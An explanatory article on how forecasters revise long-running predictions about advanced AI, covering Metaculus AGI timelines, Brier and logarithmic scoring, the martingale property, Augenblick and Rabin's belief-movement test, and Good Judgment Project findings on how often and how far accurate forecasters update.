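# How to revise long-running forecasts about advanced AI

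## Forecasts that are revised over time

A long-running forecast is a prediction that a person or group restates many times before the outcome is known. Election forecasts run for months, while forecasts about advanced AI, such as the year in which software will match human professionals or the chance that AI causes a catastrophe by 2050, run for years or decades. Forecasters revise these numbers as new models and measurements come out. Psychologists and statisticians have studied such revisions mostly in forecasting tournaments, where volunteers assign probabilities to public events and organisers score them afterwards. Two practical problems recur in this research: how often and how far to revise a forecast, and how to tell a good revision from a bad one before the outcome is known.

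A much-watched AI example is Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), a question on a public forecasting platform. It opened on 23 August 2020 and closes on 24 December 2199. Forecasters answer with a spread of dates, which they can change on any day in between. In 2020 the median answer was about 50 years away, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts. The median had moved to about 2031 by early 2025, and was 2033 a year later. Metaculus later showed a median of November 2030, with the middle half of the probability between March 2028 and October 2036.

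Someone who joined in 2020 and stayed has therefore had to decide, at each of those turns and every day between them, whether to revise their forecast. That person's answers, from the first one until the question resolves, make up a *forecast stream*. The crowd's median is also a stream, but the crowd grew from 1,499 people at one reading to about 1,900 at a later one, so some of the median's movement comes from newcomers rather than from anyone changing their mind.

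The wording of the question also affects how to interpret a series of forecasts. Metaculus defines general AI by four conditions, one of which involves robotics. 80,000 Hours thinks the definition is too strict, because robots lag behind software, and also too loose, because it leaves out long stretches of independent work and new scientific insight. A forecaster could move the predicted date later because of slow progress in robotics while becoming more impressed with AI's other abilities.

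### Three forms of AI forecast

AI forecasts are mostly probabilities that something will happen by a deadline, distributions over arrival dates, or predictions of the future value of some measured quantity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* includes all three kinds, from one survey, the April–May 2026 round of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel.

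The deadline forecast was about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% probability that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Risk forecasts usually have deadlines too. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), experts gave a 0.3% probability of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 and a 2% probability of one by 2050.

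For arrival dates, the institute asked panelists to assume that AGI comes before 2100 and then name the year. The experts' median was 2050, with a 25% probability by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Removing that assumption means multiplying these probabilities by the 80% chance that AGI comes before 2100. A person who held all these median views would therefore give AGI a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. If they later cut the 80% to 70% but left the dates alone, their chance of AGI by 2050 would drop from 40% to 35%, and anyone following only the median year would see no revision.

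Public forecasters often mix the forms and attach conditions. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that an AI good enough to replace a company's human researchers would likely arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The two forecasts concern different systems and take different forms, so subtracting one from the other, or from last quarter's figure for something else, produces a meaningless result.

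Forecasts of a measured quantity are the easiest to check. The same expert panel predicted the longest *80% time horizon* that any model would reach by the end of 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, defines this as the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes with 80% success. The figure stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by December. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Such forecasts can also quickly prove badly wrong. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, recalls forecasting in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. The score had reached 94% by September.

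Forecasts of benchmark scores give quick feedback but are less relevant. Few people care about a benchmark score for its own sake, and inferring an arrival date or a risk from one also takes judgement.

### Scoring a stream

The usual measure of accuracy for probability forecasts is the *Brier score*, a squared error. For a yes/no question, write f for the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that in fact occurred. Then

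Brier score = 2 × (1 − f)²

On the Brier scale that runs from 0 to 2, lower is better. A forecaster who was certain and right scores 0, one who was certain and wrong scores 2, and an answer of 50% scores 0.5 either way. Many people halve these scores, so that the scale runs from 0 to 1. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* uses this shorter scale, on which someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. It helps to check which scale a score uses, because 0.25 on the longer one corresponds to putting about 65% on the right answer.

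The score is *proper*, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes p but reports q expects a score of 2 × [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²], which is smallest when q equals p. Reporting a higher or lower probability than one believes, or withholding a revision to look steady, makes the expected score worse.

A stream is the series of forecasts one person makes on a question, so organisers need a rule for combining them into a single score. The Good Judgment Project, a research team that won a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency between 2011 and 2015, carried each forecast forward until the forecaster replaced it. It computed a Brier score for each day and averaged the daily scores. *Small steps to accuracy*, by Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, describes this rule and illustrates a stream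 with the question of whether Bashar al-Assad would cease to be president of Syria by 1 May 2020. The imaginary forecaster in the example starts at 25%, repeats that forecast, rises to 45% and then drops to 9%.

Assad was still in office on that date, so low numbers scored well. Suppose, to put days on the example, that the question ran for 100 of them:

| Days | Standing forecast | Brier score per day |
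|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 25% (entered again on day 30) | 0.125 |
| 51–70 | 45% | 0.405 |
| 71–100 | 9% | 0.016 |

The average is 0.148. If the forecaster had waited until day 91 to drop to 9%, the average would have been 0.226, even though the final forecast is the same. Going straight from 25% to 9% on day 51 would have given an average of 0.071. A forecaster who entered 25% on day 1 and never revised it would have scored 0.125, better than the one who revised in the wrong direction before reaching 9%. A late revision worsens the average score, and so does a mistaken one for as long as it stands.

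Metaculus also averages over time, but its score is based on the logarithm of the probability. Higher is better, and a chance-level guess scores zero. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives an example of a five-day question that resolves yes. The forecaster skips the first day, enters 40% on the second and 70% on the third, leaves the 70% in place on the fourth, and enters 80% on the fifth. The daily scores are 0, −32, +49, +49 and +68, for an average of +27.

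When a question resolves early, Metaculus enters a score of zero for each remaining day up to the scheduled close. This stops people from gaming questions that can resolve early only as yes, such as whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030. Otherwise, they could predict close to 100% at the start and lower their answer later. But the general AI question is scheduled to run for about 179 years. If it resolved in November 2030, the average would include roughly ten years of forecasts and 169 years of zeros, so even a perfect forecaster would get less than 6% of the maximum score. People probably have reasons other than points to keep revising that forecast.

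### Counting and measuring revisions

Atanasov and colleagues use three measures of how a person revises forecasts. Unlike the Brier score, these can be calculated without knowing the outcome. All three were related to accuracy in the tournament data.

*Update frequency* is the number of distinct forecasts a forecaster makes on a question, counting the first. In the Assad example it is 3, for the opening 25%, the 45% and the 9%. The repeated 25% does not count because it is a *confirmation*, a re-entry of the previous forecast. One of the forecaster's four entries was a confirmation, so the confirmation rate is 25%. Doing nothing has the same effect on the score, but it is not a confirmation and does not record that the forecaster came back to the question that day.

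*Update magnitude* is the average size of the changes, ignoring direction. The moves from 25% to 45% and from 45% to 9% are 20 and 36 percentage points, so the magnitude is (20 + 36) ÷ 2 = 28 points. Atanasov and colleagues calculate a person's magnitude for each question, then average across questions. Someone who never revises their forecast on a question has a frequency of 1 and no magnitude for that question, rather than a magnitude of zero.

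Percentage points are a natural unit for an election forecast but can badly mislead for rare events. For these, many forecasters prefer *log odds*, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). Moves from 1% to 2% and from 50% to 51% are both one percentage point, but in log odds the first is about 0.70 and the second is about 0.04, some seventeen times smaller.

The log-odds figure matters because it tracks the strength of the evidence. Going from 1% to 2% roughly doubles the odds, from 1:99 to 1:49. By Bayes' rule, that requires evidence about twice as likely if the event is coming as if it is not. Evidence of the same strength would move a 50% forecast to about 67%, while a move from 50% to 51% requires only very weak evidence.

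This problem is central to forecasts of AI catastrophe, because the experts' forecasts of 0.3% and 2% are both so low that changes in percentage points are uninformative. A forecaster who moves from 0.3% to 0.6% has doubled their estimate of the expected harm, and perhaps the case for spending money on prevention. Yet a table of updates in percentage points would show a change of only 0.3 and rank them as steadier than someone who moved an election forecast from 50% to 52%.

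The choice of score raises the same issue. If the event happens, forecasts of 1% and 0.1% get nearly equal Brier scores, 1.960 and 1.996, but clearly different logarithmic scores, −4.6 and −6.9.

Log odds are undefined at 0%, and Metaculus accepts only forecasts from 0.1% to 99.9% on yes/no questions. Log odds can also make a rounding difference look like a big revision when probabilities are very low. Someone who feels the probability is "well under one percent" and enters 0.1% one month and 0.2% the next has doubled their odds, possibly without having learned anything. For low-probability risks, it seems wise to look at changes in both percentage points and log odds, and to ask the forecaster what changed when log odds move a lot between two tiny probabilities.

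Revisions to dates and quantities need different measures. A revised arrival date can be expressed as a shift in the median year or, better for comparison, as a change in the probability of arrival by a fixed year. For quantities that grow by multiplication, it makes sense to use ratios. Todd attributes some of his low forecasts to overlooking this. On a steady logarithmic trend, a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% is as large a jump as a rise from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%.

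### Revisions without an outcome

The tournament questions that Atanasov and colleagues studied stayed open for a median of 81 days, so a forecaster could revise a forecast, see the result and learn from it within a few months. The AGI question in the expert panel runs to 2100, and the one on Metaculus runs a century beyond that. Some outcomes could never be scored, such as humans being extinct five years after AGI, to which Metaculus forecasters give a 1% chance.

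Even a risk question that resolves on schedule may provide little evidence about whose forecast was better. If no AI catastrophe happens by 2030, a forecaster who gave it a 0.3% chance gets a Brier score of 0.00002, and one who gave it a 3% chance gets 0.0018. Their probabilities differed tenfold, but their scores differ by less than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 2.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) is a dashboard on which a group of AI models forecasts catastrophic risks anew every week. The models therefore restate their forecasts about fifty times a year, though the outcomes may be decades away.

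Organisers have tried scoring long-run forecasts against something other than the outcome. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the source for *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, used reciprocal scoring on its long-run questions, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. This gives forecasters a reason to think hard now, but it also rewards revisions that bring them closer to their peers, who may all be wrong.

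Atanasov and colleagues similarly argue that early measures of skill, available before a forecaster has a track record, would be especially useful for questions that resolve far in the future, such as those about climate change or disruptive technologies. Their evidence that the frequency and magnitude of revisions indicate skill comes from questions that closed within months, so applying it to forecasts about AI in 2050 assumes that the pattern holds over decades. However, a few faults in a series of forecasts can be detected without an outcome or a track record. The clearest is that the forecaster already knows which way their next revision will go.

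## What a coherent run of revisions looks like

A forecaster can know that their next revision will probably be downward and still be reasoning well. Their forecast is faulty only if they expect the revised forecast to be lower, on average, than the current one. Critics of steadily drifting forecasts often confuse these two situations.

### Today's forecast as an average of tomorrow's

Suppose a forecaster is about to see a benchmark result that bears on whether AI will automate some job by 2030. A strong result would take their forecast to 60% and a weak one would take it to 20%. They give a strong result a 25% chance. Write H for the event and E for the strong result. H must happen either with E or without it, so

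P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not E) × P(not E) = 0.60 × 0.25 + 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.30

Under Bayes' rule, the forecaster adopts P(H|E) as the new forecast after a strong result (E) and P(H|not E) after a weak one. The right-hand side is therefore the average of tomorrow's possible forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, and today's forecast has to equal it. If the forecaster thought a strong result had an even chance, the average would be 40%, and a published forecast of 30% would be a mistake they could correct without waiting for the result.

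Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on reasoning and AI risk, named this rule in his essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. He infers from it that nobody can design an investigation that will, on average, raise their confidence in a theory.

When the rule holds at every step of a forecast stream, the stream has the *martingale property*. *Threshold Martingale* (2021), a statistics paper on how forecasts evolve, gives the definition as

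E(Xₜ₊₁ | Xₜ, Xₜ₋₁, …, X₀) = Xₜ

Given all the forecasts so far, the expected value of the next forecast is the current one. Changes therefore average zero, and earlier changes do not help to predict later ones. A forecaster who has raised a forecast three times in a row should expect no further rise on average.

Under this property, one direction can be more likely than the other. In the benchmark example, the forecaster is 75% sure that the next revision will be a fall of 10 points, and a 25% chance of a 30-point rise balances it. Carlsmith (2023) gives a more extreme case in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, an essay on how people's worry about AI changes over time. He imagines a reader who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open the newspaper. The reader's confidence will almost certainly rise to 100%, but they can't raise it to 100% in advance because there is also a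 1% chance that it will fall to zero.

Someone's possible future forecasts should average out to their forecast today, which limits the chance that a low forecast will rise far. Carlsmith notes that the chance of a forecast ever growing x-fold can be at most 1/x. If someone thought their forecast had a 60% chance of doubling, their future forecasts would average at least 1.2 times today's, since none can be below zero. A person who shares the median expert's 2% forecast of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 should give at most a 20% chance to their forecast ever reaching 10%.

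This limit is demanding for very low forecasts. Carlsmith applies it to an estimate of 0.00002% for AI-caused doom, which he takes from the sceptic David Thorstad. Someone with that estimate would have to be at least 99.99% sure that they will never see evidence that raises it above 0.2%. The limit also applies to people who are nearly certain of doom. Someone at 99.99% should think there is at most a 1% chance that they will ever drop to 99%.

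This assumes that the forecaster trusts their future judgement. Carlsmith's exception is a person with a flying phobia who knows they will think a crash much more likely once they are on the plane. That expectation is no reason to raise their estimate now. On AI, Carlsmith generally trusts his future self, because he will have seen more of it by then.

### The dispute over steady drift

Forecasts often creep in one direction for months. In *Rational predictions often update predictably*, Lewis (2023) quotes a Facebook post in which Yudkowsky complains of watching others "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions", when a better reasoner's beliefs would follow a random walk. Yudkowsky also wondered whether Metaculus would do better to forecast what its own forecast would be in three years. He takes a milder view in his essay *Update Yourself Incrementally*, where he accepts that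 a belief may weaken gradually as contrary evidence comes in, but thinks a person should give it up as soon as they realise where the evidence is heading.

Carlsmith worries about people who become alarmed each time a better AI model comes out, even though they had expected better models. He thinks he made this mistake himself. In an earlier report he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance of sufficiently advanced AI by then at 65%. Dividing the first by the second gives about an 8% chance of catastrophe if such AI arrives. Carlsmith realised that he expected to be much more frightened than an 8% chance would justify when he saw such a system, so the 5% was too low when he wrote it.

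Forecasters can check their current forecast by averaging the forecasts they expect to make later, weighted by how likely each one is. Carlsmith imagines a forecaster who is 80% sure that a future model, GPT-6 in his example, will be "scary smart". They will put the probability of doom at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so their forecast today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. If they answer 10% on instinct, they have ignored the 80% chance they already give to the model being scary smart.

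Carlsmith thinks some drift is reasonable. He thinks people should usually expect evidence to move them towards the truth, so a sceptic about AI risk should expect to become less worried over time, and should take it as a red flag if they keep becoming more worried. But he gives a counterexample, which he credits to Katja Grace. A boater is 80% sure that there is a waterfall two miles ahead, and thinks that one waterfall in ten is big enough to kill them, so their chance of dying is 8%. A mile down the river they will pass a "no waterfall" sign if there is no waterfall. Most likely there will be no sign, and the 8% will rise to 10%. The boater can predict this rise while still expecting to survive. A person who thinks AGI is likely and probably safe is in a similar position, and should expect to worry somewhat more as AGI gets closer. But the boater's predictable rise is only two points,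 and a boater who jumped to 50% on seeing no sign would have to explain what had surprised them.

Lewis goes further and argues that drift is normal in good forecasts. His example is a forecaster who in January 2022 gave Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of re-election as French president. If Macron is the favourite, the next piece of news will probably favour him too. Good news might raise the forecast to 63%, and bad news might lower it to 54%. The expected change is zero if good news is twice as likely as bad. The forecaster should still raise the forecast when expected good news arrives, because it wasn't certain to arrive. If good news keeps coming, the forecast will climb steadily.

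Lewis is right that such streams can be rational, but they need not be common. A 60% forecast has to end at 100% more often than at 0%, but the individual steps need not lean upward. Suppose a forecast starts at 60% and moves up or down one point with equal chance until it reaches 0% or 100%. It will end at 100% in 60% of cases, yet nobody could predict the direction of any single step better than chance. Whether the direction of the next revision is predictable depends on how the evidence arrives.

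A drifting stream of forecasts is therefore weak evidence of error, since both good forecasters and those who are slow to update produce it. Lewis suggests checking calibration instead, such as whether events given an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. If a forecaster's first forecasts are well calibrated but later ones on the same questions are increasingly underconfident, the forecaster is probably updating too slowly. This test requires a long record of resolved questions.

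He also warns that a crowd moving towards someone's forecast doesn't prove that person's skill. Suppose a well-calibrated crowd gives 90% on each of ten questions, one person gives 99%, and nine of the events happen. On those nine, the crowd moves towards the person's view, so they appear to have been ahead of it. But their average Brier score is worse, at 0.196 against the crowd's 0.180, because their larger error on the tenth question outweighs their smaller errors on the other nine.

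*Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* analyzed about 1,000 yes/no questions and found that daily changes in the crowd's forecasts mostly tended to reverse, which it attributes to noise. Only the questions with the most predictions showed some momentum, with a correlation of very roughly 0.1 between one change and the next. At that strength, a rise of 10 points would predict a further rise of about one point, so even on these questions daily changes were only slightly predictable. A test of daily changes could miss slower drift over years.

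### Deadlines and arrival dates

Questions about whether something will happen by a fixed date produce the plainest case of innocent drift. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening within five years and a *constant hazard*, meaning that its chance of happening in the coming year stays the same for as long as it hasn't happened. The chance that it doesn't happen in five years is 40%, so the chance that it doesn't happen in any one year is 0.4^(1/5), or about 83%, and the yearly hazard is about 17%. If the event still hasn't happened with n years left, the forecast should be 1 − 0.4^(n/5).

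| Uneventful years so far | Forecast | Fall over the next year if nothing happens (83% likely) | Rise if the event happens (17% likely) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 8 points | 40 points |
| 1 | 52% | 10 points | 48 points |
| 2 | 42% | 12 points | 58 points |
| 3 | 31% | 14 points | 69 points |
| 4 | 17% | 17 points | 83 points |

In every row, the likely fall and the unlikely rise balance when weighted by probability, apart from rounding. Each year the forecaster is 83% sure that the forecast will fall, and the falls get bigger. In 40% of cases, the forecast falls to zero without ever being revised upward. Lewis is plainly right here, and the martingale property still holds. *Updating on the passage of time and conditional prediction curves* explains that there is no conflict because each year that passes without the event is itself evidence. Lewis adds that people who anticipate the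 decline by going straight to zero will turn out to be overconfident.

When a question has a fixed deadline, a forecaster who keeps the same probability as time passes needs to explain why, because an unchanged number can hide a large change of view. If a forecaster gives an event a 60% chance of happening within five years, and still gives it 60% after three years in which it hasn't happened, only two years remain. Their forecast now implies a yearly hazard of about 37%, more than double the original.

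A constant hazard is a poor model of most AI milestones. Forecasters can see benchmarks and products improve even in a year without AGI, and this progress may raise the hazard enough to outweigh the loss of time before the deadline. Uncertainty about whether the hazard is high or low, however, should make the forecast fall faster than in the table, because each year without AGI is a sign that the hazard is low.

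Forecasts of arrival dates drift later for a related reason. With the same 17% yearly hazard but no deadline, the median arrival is always about 3.8 years away, because a constant hazard is *memoryless*, meaning that the time already waited doesn't change the expected remaining wait. The median date therefore moves one year later for each year that passes without the event. At the start of 2026 it is late 2029, and a year later, if nothing has happened, it is late 2030.

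The martingale property doesn't rule this out even on average, because it applies to probabilities and expected values, not medians. In this example, the average of next year's possible medians, counting the actual date if the event has happened, is about 0.3 years later than today's median. The probability of arrival by a fixed year has no such drift on average, which is another reason to convert revised dates into probabilities before judging them.

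Metaculus' median date for general AI moved two years later between early 2025 and early 2026. A memoryless forecaster, who always expects the same remaining wait, would have moved one year later over that period without any new evidence. The median had previously moved much further towards earlier dates. The passage of time can't explain that move, so it required either new evidence or a change in who was forecasting.

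### A test of total movement

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) turns the martingale property into a test that doesn't require knowing what the right forecast was. On average, a coherent forecaster who changes their mind a lot should be learning a lot, and so should end up more certain.

They measure *belief movement* by squaring each change in the forecast and adding up the squares. They measure the uncertainty of a forecast p as p(1 − p), which is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. If the forecast moves from p to q, then

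movement − reduction in uncertainty = (q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

When the forecast is p, the factor (2p − 1) is already fixed, and p − q averages zero by the martingale property. So expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty, over one step or any number of steps. If the question resolves, the final uncertainty is zero, so the expected total movement equals the initial uncertainty, p(1 − p).

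For a stream that starts at 30%, this is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The benchmark example at the start, followed by the outcome, can go four ways:

| Stream | Probability | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| 30% → 60% → 100% | 15% | 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25 |
| 30% → 60% → 0% | 10% | 0.09 + 0.36 = 0.45 |
| 30% → 20% → 100% | 15% | 0.01 + 0.64 = 0.65 |
| 30% → 20% → 0% | 60% | 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 |

Weighted by probability, the movements average 0.21. The average would be the same if the forecaster learned nothing until the outcome, or received a hundred small hints before it. None of the four streams has a movement of exactly 0.21, and the most common stream's movement is less than a quarter of that.

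Because each change is squared, a forecast that drops from 30% to 0% in one step has a movement of 0.09, while one that gets there in thirty one-point steps has a movement of only 0.003. Likewise, if the event never happens, the 60% deadline forecast has a total movement of about 0.08, compared with an expected 0.24. The expected figure is higher because it also includes the rarer streams in which the event arrives late and the forecast jumps from 17% to 100%.

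Thomas Kwa used the same arithmetic in *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*. A forecast that starts at 50% has an expected total movement of 0.25. Each one-point step uses up 0.0001, so a forecast that moves only in one-point steps will take about 2,500 of them to reach certainty, or four or five a week over ten years. A reply to Kwa describes someone whose 50% comes from spreading the chance of doom evenly over the next ten years. That forecast falls by about 0.1 points in an average week and moves by more than a point only if doom arrives. Both streams are coherent, so the test doesn't require any particular number of revisions. Kwa and his critic later agreed that people shouldn't consciously aim for a one-point change every week.

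### How many streams the test needs

A single stream can fail the test only by being very erratic. Augenblick and Rabin derive a cutoff for movement that a coherent forecaster will exceed at most 5% of the time. For a stream that starts at 30% and resolves, the cutoff is about 2.5, or about twelve times the expected movement. A forecaster would have to move between 30% and 70% sixteen times to reach it. Augenblick and Rabin believe the true cutoff is lower. No single stream can fail for moving too little, because the low movement could always come from a long, gradual decline like the one on the deadline question.

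With many streams, an analyst can check whether movement minus uncertainty reduction averages zero. Augenblick and Rabin advise doing this only when the total movement in the data is at least 3 or, for resolved questions, when the starting values of p(1 − p) add up to at least 3. Reaching that threshold takes about 15 questions that start at 30%, more than 150 that start at 2%, or about 1,000 that start at 0.3%, the experts' median for an AI catastrophe by 2030. The streams should also be independent, which questions about AI risk seldom are. The test is close to useless for such low probabilities, so a programme using it would need many questions with probabilities closer to 50%.

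Even 15 questions may reveal little about whether a forecaster's revisions are coherent. In Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, ten streams of forecasts were enough to detect a moderate overreactor only 10% of the time, compared with a normal false-alarm rate of 5%. With 100 streams, the detection rate was 62%.

The test works between any two dates, so it can also apply to questions that haven't resolved. Suppose a forecast goes from 30% to 45%, 25%, 40% and back to 30%. Its movement is 0.095, but the forecaster ends up no more certain than at the start. One such stream means little, but if most of a person's streams looked like this, the person would probably be reacting to noise.

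### Reading a failed test

Augenblick and Rabin divide movement by uncertainty reduction, a ratio that should average 1 for a coherent forecaster. In a large geopolitical forecasting tournament, the ratio was 1.20, or 20% too much movement. Forecasts tend to slip back towards 50% when the ratio is above 1 and to continue towards 0% or 100% when it is below 1.

Several habits produce each pattern. Augenblick and Rabin describe them with a version of Bayes' rule written in odds:

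new odds = (old odds)^α × (odds from the evidence)^β

A coherent forecaster has α = β = 1. In their example the forecaster starts at a correct 20% and sees one piece of evidence that points the right way 80% of the time. It will favour the event with a probability of 32%, which gives these averages:

| Forecaster | After evidence for | After evidence against | Average next forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
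| Coherent | 50% | 6% | 20% |
| Overreacts to evidence (β = 2) | 80% | 2% | 27% |
| Gives the old forecast too little weight (α = ½) | 67% | 11% | 29% |
| Underreacts to evidence (β = ½) | 33% | 11% | 18% |
| Gives the old forecast too much weight (α = 2) | 20% | 2% | 7% |

The overreactor and the person who neglects their old forecast both drift towards 50% on average, so their forecasts move too much. The other two biased forecasters drift away from 50% and move too little. The ratio alone can't distinguish the two habits in each pair. This matters when giving advice, because an overreactor needs to trust the news less, while someone who neglects their old forecast needs to remember what they already knew.

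Random error also creates excess movement. If a forecaster types 34% one week and 30% the next while believing 32% both times, the test counts the change as a revision. Augenblick and Rabin found that this effect is small unless the error is large. When 95% of the reported values fell within a 10-point-wide band around a true belief of 50%, the ratio rose only to 1.02. With a 20-point band, it rose to 1.08. Rounding had small and erratic effects.

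Researchers have begun to run similar checks on language models, which can easily produce many forecasts. *Martingale Score* (2025), by He and colleagues, tests whether a model's current belief predicts its next revision, using questions from sources including Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket. The test plots each revision against the belief that preceded it and fits a line, which is flat for a coherent forecaster. An upward slope indicates entrenchment, where high beliefs rise further and low ones fall further. A downward slope indicates overreaction.

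*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies both this slope and Augenblick and Rabin's test to AI agents, and corrects both for noise. Uncorrected noise can look like overreaction, because a belief that an analyst has measured too high will seem to fall at the next measurement. These checks would suit AIRO's weekly model forecasts, though the low probabilities there would limit their usefulness.

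### Coherent and wrong

A forecaster can pass all these tests and still be inaccurate. Augenblick and Rabin point out that someone who correctly applies Bayes' rule to a mistaken picture of the world may produce coherent streams. Adding the real outcome to the end of each stream catches many such forecasters, but not all. A person who ignores one kind of evidence still passes, because their forecasts match those of a coherent person who never received it. Someone could follow AI benchmarks closely, never read anything about robotics, and have a ratio of 1.

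The test also misses predictable revisions that start at 50%, where the factor (2p − 1) is zero. If a forecaster always opened at 50% and moved to 75% a week later, anyone could predict the revision, but the test would count that step as exactly the right amount of movement. The test can also miss errors that cancel out. Augenblick and Rabin found that prices in a sports betting market passed almost perfectly overall, even though they overreacted early in games and underreacted later.

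Conversely, some forecasters are well calibrated but fail the movement test. If someone remembers only the latest piece of evidence but interprets it correctly, then when they say 80%, the event happens 80% of the time, yet their forecasts keep jumping around until the question closes. Calibration compares each forecast with the outcome, while the movement test compares forecasts with one another, so it makes sense to use both where outcomes exist.

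To test whether a forecaster's revisions to an arrival date are too large, an analyst needs the forecaster's whole distribution, or at least its variance, and not just a median year. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values could come from a coherent forecaster if the range of possible outcomes is wide enough. An expected AGI date that swings by ten years every few months may therefore be coherent for someone who thinks AGI could take centuries. With the whole distribution, the analyst can treat each range of years as its own yes/no question and add up the movements.

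## How often and how far accurate forecasters revise

Coherence tests compare a forecaster's revisions with one another. To learn which revision habits go with accuracy, researchers need many people to forecast the same questions and those questions to resolve, as happened in the Good Judgment Project's tournament. Atanasov and colleagues analysed all four of its seasons and found that the most accurate forecasters revised often and in small steps. Other people would probably not become more accurate by copying them, however.

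The main sample was 515 volunteers who had each revised a forecast on at least ten questions. They worked alone, without seeing anyone else's forecasts, on 481 geopolitical questions. The average person answered 113 of these and revised a forecast on 43. People chose their own questions, and some were easier than others, so the researchers scored each person relative to everyone else on the same question, in standard deviations.

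Luck could still have distorted the comparison. If the news happens to bear out someone's first forecast, that person scores well and has little reason to revise, so small revisions and good scores would go together on that question even if nobody had any skill. The researchers therefore split each person's questions at random into two halves, measured revision habits on one half, and used them to predict accuracy on the other. They did this with fifty random splits.

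Revision habits were very stable. A person's update frequency on one half of the questions correlated 0.98 with their frequency on the other half. The same correlation was 0.79 for update magnitude and 0.75 for accuracy. The average person made 2.0 forecasts per question, counting the first, and changed their forecast by 20 percentage points per update.

### The size of the differences

An untrained forecaster with average habits had a predicted Brier score of 0.36, on the scale from 0 to 2. The table shows the predicted score when one habit is one standard deviation below or above the mean and the others are average.

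| Habit | One standard deviation below | Brier score | One standard deviation above | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update frequency | 1.1 forecasts per question | 0.39 | 2.8 forecasts per question | 0.33 |
| Update magnitude | 10 points | 0.33 | 31 points | 0.39 |
| Confirmation rate | 1% of forecasts | 0.35 | 37% of forecasts | 0.37 |

On a yes/no question, a score of 0.33 corresponds to putting about 59% on the right answer, and 0.39 to about 56%. These differences are useful, but neither habit alone separates good forecasters from bad ones.

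The result for confirmations is weaker. People who revise often also confirm often, and the raw correlation between confirming and accuracy was close to zero. Confirming was linked to lower accuracy only after the researchers controlled for the frequency and magnitude of revisions, and the link was no longer clear once they also controlled for test scores. So it would be a mistake to discourage people from re-entering a forecast they still believe.

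Frequency and magnitude still predicted accuracy when Atanasov and colleagues added scores for intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness, and magnitude was the strongest predictor in that model. Both effects shrank when they added each person's accuracy on the first half of the questions. The coefficient for magnitude fell from 0.098 to 0.024 and the one for frequency went from −0.079 to −0.037, while the coefficient for past accuracy was 0.173. (Positive coefficients mean larger errors. The article's text gives the 0.024 a minus sign, but its regression table shows it as positive, as it was in 97% of the splits.) Someone who already has a forecaster's track record therefore learns only a little more from how that person revises.

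The two habits add up. The researchers divided people at the median for each one, which was 1.6 forecasts per question and 19 points per revision, and scored the four groups on the other half of the questions:

| Revisions | Forecasters | Brier score | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, infrequent | 164 | 0.432 | 0.023 | 0.174 |
| Small, infrequent | 94 | 0.394 | 0.010 | 0.200 |
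| Large, frequent | 93 | 0.374 | 0.014 | 0.224 |
| Small, frequent | 164 | 0.292 | 0.002 | 0.293 |

Lower *calibration error* is better, as is higher *discrimination*, which measures how well forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. The Brier score equals the calibration error, minus the discrimination, plus a term for question difficulty, which was 0.583 for every group. The best and worst groups' Brier scores differ by 0.140, and 0.119 of that comes from discrimination. People who made small, frequent revisions were better calibrated, but their main advantage was better discrimination.

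After each season, the project gave the top 2% of forecasters the title of *superforecaster* and put them in teams. The 175 superforecasters made an average of 5.1 forecasts per question and changed them by 11 points at a time. Among them, too, people who made smaller revisions were more accurate, and the relationship was as strong as in the main sample. The coefficient for frequency was about a third smaller than in the main sample and no longer statistically significant. The smaller sample explains part of that, but a sixth forecast on a question may also add less than a second one.

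### Good first forecasts and fresh last ones

Atanasov and colleagues then scored people's first and last forecasts on each question separately. Each coefficient below is the change in error, in standard deviations, for a one-standard-deviation increase in the habit.

| Habit | First forecast | Last forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Higher update frequency | 0.007 (no clear effect) | −0.181 |
| Larger update magnitude | 0.121 | 0.044 |

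People who made small revisions were already more accurate in their first forecasts. They made smaller changes because they had less to correct, and they seem to have known this. By the last third of the time a question was open, the size of someone's revisions no longer predicted their accuracy.

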